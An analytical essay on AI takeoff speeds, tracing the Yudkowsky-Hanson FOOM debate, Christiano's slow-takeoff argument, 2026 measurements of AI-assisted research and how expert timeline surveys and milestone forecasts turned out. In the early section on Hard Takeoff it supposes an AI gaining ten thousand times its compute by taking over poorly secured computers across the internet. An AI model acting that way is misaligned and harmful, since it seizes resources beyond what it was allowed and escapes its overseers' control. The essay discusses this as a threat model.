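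Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to compound interest. A bond that pays a fixed amount *m* each year has paid *m* × *t* after *t* years. If the investor keeps buying more bonds with the income, growth depends on the total so far, *dy*/*dt* = *m* × *y*, and the total grows as *e*^(*mt*). Engineers improve technology, but so far the technology has not improved the engineers' brains in return. Yudkowsky thought that once it did, the process would either run out of improvements or accelerate rapidly. People could keep up with it only if diminishing returns were exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

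A reader objected that *m* can take any value. If it is 0.03 per year, the total doubles in 23 years, but if it is 3 per year, the total doubles in 12 weeks. The equation alone doesn't show whether growth will be fast or slow, so the argument needs an estimate of *m*, which Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate. He answered a similar objection by saying that only a tiny part of the possible range of speeds is convenient for people. But as another reader pointed out, people would do all the early work, and the AI would depend on their economy for some time afterwards. That is a good reason to expect at least the first stage to move at a human pace.

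Yudkowsky also described how a slow process might suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then gains 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly secured computers across the internet. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement benefits from the extra hardware too.

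He expected the sharpest acceleration when an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He guessed this would happen at about the time the AI's design could handle anything people can. So even in 2008 he expected the sharpest acceleration near human level, although he allowed that self-improvement might start earlier.

Hanson agreed that AI might make the world economy grow hundreds of times faster, but he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He distinguished an AI system's "architecture", its most basic and least separable features, from its "content", the many small parts it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards and share what they make, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead.

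To win, a single project would need a rapid series of powerful insights into architecture. Hanson considered twenty such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would make the system about a million (2²⁰) times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

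Hanson had made a related argument in a 2006 mailing list message, *Two draft papers*. He pointed out that a person can share ideas within their own head far more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share with each other. A modest advantage in internal communication would therefore not let one AI outpace the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AI systems to trade knowledge, because two AIs that see an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and neither could use the other's directly. He expected developers to find it easier to train a new system on standard examples than to import knowledge from an old one.

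Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw language models. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. When asked whether he was using neural networks, Yudkowsky answered "I think emphatically not". He thought running them on a computer as powerful as a brain was one of many ways to avoid understanding intelligence. Language models have since gained broad abilities from raw text and a fairly simple architecture. But that text contains a large part of human knowledge, which Hanson had said an AI would need to inherit.

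A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* said that developers mostly retrain systems without reusing parts, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but that human content has turned out to matter a lot, which supports Hanson's view. Developers do share in other ways, though, by publishing methods and code and by training small models on the answers of larger ones.

The two men debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that votes for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32 and votes for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, so the debate seems mainly to have made people less sure.

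### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's new Go program as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. One laboratory had built it from a few simple parts, without a market of specialised suppliers. Within about two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human. This had happened without self-improvement, so Yudkowsky concluded that even he had been too cautious about the speed of progress. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against its progress.

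The speed is less striking when compared with earlier progress. Go programs had gained roughly one stone a year since 1980, a stone being the unit players use for handicaps. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That is close to the old trend. The sharper rise came afterwards, when DeepMind put a large team and a lot of hardware into a game that few others were working on. Training AlphaGo Zero took more computation than any earlier system in OpenAI's 2018 survey. Yudkowsky stressed that it used only four of Google's AI chips, but that figure covers only the hardware it needed to play.

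Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more addition to computer science's many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected human-level AI to do the same.

Hanson had argued in *How Different AGI Software*, written after the earlier AlphaGo, that a small, secretive team can greatly improve one of a firm's products, but a nation depends on so many products that no single invention changes its wealth by much. He thought human-level AI would be more like a nation because it would need many different abilities. A reader gave an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be difficult for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 points of playing strength in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less.

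Hanson later wrote, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large advances happen, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the expected frequency of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. His argument understates what one advance can show. Suppose 10% of advances are large if AI progress is unusually lumpy, and 5% are if it is ordinary. Someone who starts out 20% confident that it is lumpy should become 33% confident after one large advance and 50% confident after a second, independent one.

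Hanson suggested using citations to test whether a few huge advances dominate machine learning. In most fields, the number of citations per paper follows nearly the same curve once it is divided by the field's average. If a few huge advances dominated machine learning, its curve should be more unequal, but Hanson expected it not to be. He recognised that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field, regardless of how big the advance was, in which case every field would look alike. A commenter objected that steady research can still produce a sudden result. Many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but none of them added to the size of the explosion until the whole device worked.

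Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used a simple, standard design and a lot of computation, and they could compete with specialised systems. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that simple general methods can replace complicated specialised ones. It gives less support to his claim about sudden progress, because GPT-3's loss was almost exactly what the scaling law had predicted.

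### A little help before a lot

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for the opposing view without relying on Hanson's economics. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, because that is easier. Research would speed up slightly, then somewhat more, and only later enormously.

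*Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post by Christiano, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change, because doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times as fast as the economy grows now. He thought the two sides disagreed mainly about what happens before very powerful AI exists. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while supporters of a fast takeoff expected something to keep those systems much less useful.

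Small increases in automation can still produce large increases in speed. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no longer limited by people |

Automating the first 50% of research only doubles its speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. If automation advanced by ten percentage points a year, very little would seem to happen for most of a decade. A supporter of Christiano could reply that AI will do the last few tasks slowly or badly at first, which would make the final speedup more gradual. Research also needs experiments, which take time and chips even when AI plans them.

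Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay at length. Yudkowsky objected to some of its wording because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come at a later date. The speed of takeoff and the arrival date of human-level AI are separate questions, since somebody could expect human-level AI in 2030 after a gradual build-up, or in 2060 without one.

### What MIRI gave up, and what it kept

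Soares and Bensinger gave up part of the older picture in 2022, writing that the big lesson of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it did much self-improvement. If its mind were messy enough, it might work out how to build dangerous nanotechnology before how to redesign itself. They still considered early self-improvement quite possible. Soares also accepted the criticism that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. He recalled estimating at a January 2015 conference that it had a 10% to 40% chance of going all the way to AGI.

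Christiano replied that this missed his main objection. He asked why anyone would expect AI to be so much better at AI research than at other work. Programs that wrote code were improving much like programs in other fields and seemed likely to reach human level around the same time. They also programmed in human styles with human tools, and had nothing like the built-in sense for code that Yudkowsky had planned for a seed AI.

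Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky's comparison to a chain reaction in uranium, which suggests that everything changes when *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, passes 1. Christiano thought *k* was above 1 long before takeoff, because technology already helps people improve technology. He expected AI to contribute only a little to this growth at first, so he thought the ordinary rate of AI progress was a reasonable guide to how fast takeoff would be. He expected important new ideas to cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred.

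Soares answered that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold like the one that separates people from chimpanzees, and self-improvement would only add to the effect. He thought self-improvement would also be harder to start in "a huge opaque model" than in a clean design, so it might not matter until late. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. Another participant argued that the ability to do science looks like a threshold. They reasoned that a general method that can do astrophysics as well as people should be able to do biochemistry too, so many abilities would arrive together.

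By this stage Christiano and Soares disagreed less about self-improvement than about whether general ability would come suddenly. Christiano offered to test this with forecasts for the next five years. Soares found it easier to predict the results of particular experiments than the progress of the whole field. The thread ended without an agreed test.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, meaning that engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters but not the mind that results. Yudkowsky had planned almost the opposite for a seed AI. The danger they warn about no longer requires the first powerful AI to understand its own design.

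### Anthropic's measurements in 2026

By 2026, AI developers were using their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported how much its model Claude contributed in a post called *When AI builds itself*, and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the podcaster Wiblin (2026), discussed the results in July. Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. On difficult, open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

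These figures show that Claude does a lot of the programming, but programming is only part of AI research. If writing code took 30% of researchers' time and became instant, research would be about 1.4 times as fast (1 / 0.7). More code also doesn't always mean more progress, since a team will write the most useful programs first. Employees told Anthropic that Claude's code was as good as their own, but Wiblin notes that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

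Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose research directions, which would matter more. The company's new model, Mythos, proposed a better direction in 64% of cases where researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they believed they had chosen well. AI models judged which direction was better, knowing how the work had turned out.

Anthropic selected the cases behind the 64% for human error, so it isn't the rate at which Mythos would beat the researcher overall. If a tenth of all decisions were mistakes, and these rates applied generally, Mythos would beat the researcher in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24% of cases. Even if half were mistakes, it would do so in only 42%. Mythos's advice could still be valuable if researchers could tell which suggestions were good.

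Faster progress would be better evidence of self-improvement than any of these figures. With Mythos, Anthropic's internal index of capabilities showed about six months of progress in three. Staff then used Mythos heavily in their own research. If it had greatly accelerated that work, its successor should have kept up the new pace or exceeded it, but over the next two months progress returned to the old rate.

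Wiblin's explanation is that Mythos was much bigger than earlier models, rumoured to be about five times their size. That would produce a single jump, after which the old trend would resume. He warns that two data points so close together can't settle the question. Still, they count against a large and immediate acceleration, and they fit Christiano's expectation that AI would help a little before it helped a lot.

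Access to chips probably limits the effect. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's own documents that the company considers compute more important to its research than staff. Economists often describe a case like this with a formula such as

research output = researchers^0.3 × compute^0.7,

where the exponents, invented here, express how much each input matters. With the same chips, ten times as many researchers would then double the output, and a thousand times as many would raise it about eightfold. Anthropic's experience points the same way. Its research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in the speed of progress.

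Better software could get round the shortage, because a method that needs half the compute lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles how much research AI can do, the process speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

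Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his doctorate, ten years earlier, would now take an afternoon. Tools had made that work hundreds of times faster, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. This is one anecdote about selected tasks, but it suggests that new problems can take up the time saved by even very large gains in productivity. Hanson made the same point in 2008, writing that a self-improvement loop must be much stronger than everything working against it.

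Christiano's claim that AI would reach human level at programming and other work at about the same time has turned out to be partly wrong. Programming is one of AI's strongest skills, as Yudkowsky expected, though not for the reason he gave. Code is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and companies have concentrated on it because programmers are expensive and automated programming helps them build AI. AI has been slower to master less well-defined work. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The models managed most daily business, but the one running the shop did almost no long-term planning. If choosing what to research is more like running a shop than writing code, people may still be needed long after AI writes nearly all the programs.

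### How today's loop differs from a seed AI

| | Seed AI | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough for one team to design | Billions of parameters or more, trained in large data centres |
| Transparency | Built so that its makers, and the AI itself, understand each part | Researchers understand the training method but little of what the parameters do |
| Who improves it | The AI rewrites its own design | People and current models together build the next model |
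| Concentration | One project pulls far ahead | Several companies build comparable models |

In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* came close to describing how AI systems are built today. The commenter guessed that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned values. The AI would gain little from rewriting the code and might be unable to understand the values. It could still build a better AI from scratch, but it would then have the same problem as people in making sure its successor shared its goals.

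People have improved neural networks for years without understanding their parameters, by changing the training method or the data and measuring what happens. A model can do the same, so the networks' lack of transparency is less of an obstacle to self-improvement than it seems. But each attempt requires a new training run, whereas a seed AI was supposed to edit itself directly. Self-improvement through training is therefore slower and depends on the supply of chips.

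Methods have spread quickly between companies, as Hanson would have predicted. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI announced o1. Still, a lead of a few months could become decisive if progress were fast enough. On a scale where abilities grow tenfold a year, a four-month lead makes the leader 2.2 times as capable as its nearest rival, but if they grew a millionfold a year, the same lead would make it 100 times as capable. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* made this argument by pointing out that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States, and that four years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

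Training also costs far more than the Singularity Institute could ever have spent, so only a few organisations can afford it. In how concentrated it is, today's AI industry falls between the single project Yudkowsky imagined and Hanson's market of many developers trading parts.

### How to tell the two pictures apart

To tell when self-improvement begins, researchers need to measure how much AI speeds up research when the supply of chips stays the same. The share of code that AI writes can't show when it begins, because that share could reach 100% while people still made every important decision. A general index of capabilities can't either, because it also rises when companies buy more chips.

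An outside organisation could give similar research teams the same number of chips and three months to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Some teams would work without AI, and others would use models from different years. If teams with the newest model cut the compute by 40% and teams without AI cut it by 20%, the first group would have made 2.3 times as much progress, measured in halvings. Repeating the test with each new model would show how this ratio changes. A gradual rise, such as 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.3, would support Christiano, while a ratio that stayed near 1.1 and then jumped to 20 would support those who expect a threshold.

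A trial like this would be expensive, and it might miss ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale, as most of the transformer's advantage did, so the organisers would need to test each team's best methods in bigger training runs. Giving some teams more chips and others more copies of the AI would also show which of the two was limiting research.

One group of teams should consist only of AI models, since a seed AI was supposed to keep improving itself without its programmers. If those teams kept finding improvements as fast as human researchers while the same models still failed at most ordinary jobs, self-improvement would have come early, much as Yudkowsky first imagined. If the teams matched human researchers only once the models could also do most ordinary jobs, it would have come late.

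## How the dated forecasts turned out

Many older forecasts named a year, and we can now check the ones whose year has passed. Surveys provide the fairest test because they recorded what a whole group of researchers expected before anyone knew who would be right.

### The first surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to four groups. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

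| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The AGI researchers gave the earliest dates and were the most willing to reply, so they had a large influence on the overall median. Toby Walsh made this criticism in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. In early 2017, he put the same question to 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists. The AI researchers' median was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065.

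Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. About a third of respondents chose methods nobody had yet discovered. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of the AGI group but by none of the most-cited authors. Most respondents did not pick neural networks, the method behind nearly all the later progress, even after AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest.

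Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought such surveys gave a misleading picture of expert opinion. In March 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni presented the results in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016).

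Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, summarised their main criticisms as poor survey design and misleading interpretation. Dafoe and Russell also found Etzioni's results similar to Müller and Bostrom's, and Etzioni apologised. The criticism of the design is fair, because someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and expected superintelligence some years later would have had to tick "more than 25 years", the same answer as someone who expected superintelligence in 2500.

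The survey by Grace and colleagues, also from 2016, had a larger and better defined sample. They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the previous year, and 352 replied. They left the subject of the survey out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, the idea behind seed AI, was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely.

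### Every task or every occupation

Researchers in the 2016 survey gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2061 and every occupation by 2138. These dates are hard to reconcile. A machine that could do every task could also do every job made up of those tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

Respondents who had studied in North America put the full automation of AI research about 124 years away, even though as a group they expected machines to do every task within 74 years. Grace and colleagues gave the two main questions to different people, so few individuals contradicted themselves. But the answers suggest that most respondents had no settled date in mind. Perhaps people asked about a particular job think of obstacles that they overlook when asked about "every task".

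The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% gave dates about 30% closer than the dates implied by the answers of those who gave the chance for a fixed year. Where respondents had studied made an even bigger difference, and those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years.

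The gap between tasks and occupations persisted in later surveys. The researchers who ran the 2023 round, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, could not fully explain it either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. One remedy is to combine both sets of answers and report a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and finds a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents the respondents' answers much better than a single year would.

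### How the medians moved

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate team surveyed a similar group in 2019, using an easier definition of human-level AI as the ability to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (over 90% of tasks) | |
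| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the account | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly moved for six years, although the transformer, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all appeared in that time. The 2019 team also surveyed people who had taken part in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the 49 people with comparable answers had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though a change that size could be chance in such a small group. New respondents were more optimistic than those of 2016 about 13 of 18 narrower achievements. For instance, they expected an AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner. But their date for human-level AI was no earlier.

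*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023, so the groups were not identical, but the timing suggests that many researchers changed their minds only after using a product themselves, even though the scaling laws had been public for more than two years by then.

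AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* published the newest results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them. The expected wait had shrunk by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are time that had passed, and the other 19 are a change of opinion.

AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before most reasoning models and useful coding agents existed, so 2042 does not measure opinion in late 2026. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names.

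### Twenty milestones in ten years

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026. Nine of the 20 involve language or speech, five are games and two need robot hands.

The forecasts are hard to score because the survey asked when each milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tries to master a particular game, nobody finds out whether one could have.

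*Forecasting AI Progress* counted only public achievements. By that measure, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, and two were. The difference was within the range expected from chance. In early 2023 Patrick Levermore published a more generous scoring on the Effective Altruism Forum, based on his own judgement of what was feasible. He found that respondents had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had been reached. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate. Both scorings suggest that respondents were about right on average over the first six years or so.

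The table covers eleven of the 32 milestones, including some whose forecast dates have not yet passed. "Too slow" means that AI reached the milestone before the forecast date.

| Milestone | Even-odds date from 2016 | What happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not achieved by January 2022 | Too fast |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019 | About right |
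| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Early 2022 | Robots in later demonstrations were still slower | Too fast |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 | Disputed |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models can do this in widely used languages | About right |
| Write a simple sorting program | 2024 | Language models could by 2021 | Too slow |
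| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57 did so on the standard 57 in March 2020 | Too slow |
| Write a high-marking school history essay | Early 2026 | GPT-4 could in 2023 | Too slow |
| Compose and produce a US Top 40 song | Late 2027 | AI songs have topped smaller charts | Disputed, not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Around 2034 | No known success | Not yet due |
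| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a higher score in 2025 | Much too slow |

Several of these judgements depend on how strictly one reads the milestone. AlphaStar beat two professionals in early 2019, but nobody has shown that it would win half its games against the best players. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker but did not enter the World Series of Poker. The Go milestone limits the program to the amount of practice a human gets, far less than AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero had, so AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol before the survey began did not meet it.

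For the essay milestone, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the US history exam that high-school students take for college credit, which includes essays marked by people. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors, which is easy if they only look for copied text but less certain if they also check for AI writing.

The song forecast is harder to judge. In November 2025, a song credited to the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's country downloads chart, which can take only a few thousand sales. That falls well short of the Top 40, but the survey question was about a song "good enough" to get there, and chart success also depends on promotion and fame.

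DeepSeek reported that a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, while the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen solutions. Even so, the respondents' Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late, the largest error in the table.

The size of a forecast's error can also depend on how the answers are combined. For Atari, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and got early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* used the same answers but took the median of the numbers that define each curve, which gives less weight to extreme answers, and got late 2033. The forecast was five years too late by the first method and more than thirteen years too late by the second.

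Respondents expected robots to fold laundry about four years before programs could write a good school essay, but programs managed the essay first. Their forecast dates were too late for writing and mathematics and too early for manual work. Brooks's predictions about delivery robots held up because progress on physical tasks was slow.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made one of the best-known failed forecasts of 2016. At a conference in Toronto that November he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

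Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton was partly right about the images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. But radiologists still made the decisions. They also choose which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and deal with cases unlike any in a program's training data. Hinton had drawn a conclusion about a whole occupation from a forecast about one task. The survey respondents who gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks may have been illogical, but they had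 noticed that automating an occupation is harder than automating individual tasks within it.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

Progress on long tasks now gets more attention than any single milestone. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

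chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* is how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 0.9, an invented value. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes.

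The time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that, according to Wiblin. By July 2026 the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. That was the limit of what METR could measure, and METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable.

Wiblin warns against reading too much into these figures. The tasks are clearly specified, and most have results that a computer can check, so they suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards unusually well. He also has two doubts about the measurement itself:

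- The people METR times have never seen the code before. Someone who worked with it every day might need a tenth of the time, which would shorten the model's horizon accordingly.
- A 50% success rate is too low for replacing staff. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third.

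ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

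The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months undermines any claim that these models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that keeping track of a long series of events is still a weakness, at least without additional software. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek report on an article by the news agency. In early October the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the researchers, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two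 years and 19% expected it in three to five.

But 52% said that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that AGI would arrive within five years or was already here. Some may have expected the breakthrough soon, and others may not have thought very carefully about the questions, but a small online poll can't show which.

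Gary Marcus rejected the claim that Astra was AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in a spring 2026 survey expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses an easier standard, the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of meeting it by 2034. Its author, Scott Alexander, thinks current models are intelligent enough in one sense, but get confused, lack initiative, misjudge their situation and make things up.

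Different definitions explain part of this disagreement. A system that passes exams in every subject but can't be trusted with a month of office work would meet some definitions and fail others. The two sides also disagree about the facts, mainly whether the remaining failures will disappear as quickly as earlier ones did. Even specialists can change their minds quickly. Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then wrote two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin points out that Epoch AI's capabilities index had stayed on trend throughout.

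### Were the forecasters too slow?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with the results by October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he argued that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The forecasts included his own and some by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

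| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at which models succeed 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
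| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. According to Todd, what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, though 18 months is three times as long as they predicted. *AI 2027*, a rapid-takeoff scenario that many readers had thought extreme, was also among the more accurate forecasts. Events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

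The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not finished checking it, and Todd warns that this could take years. OpenAI has since published solutions to hundreds of less famous problems.

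He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the old rate, so he often guessed halfway between the two. He also misjudged low scores, where even a small rise can be a doubling. If a score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it passes 60% after four more steps.

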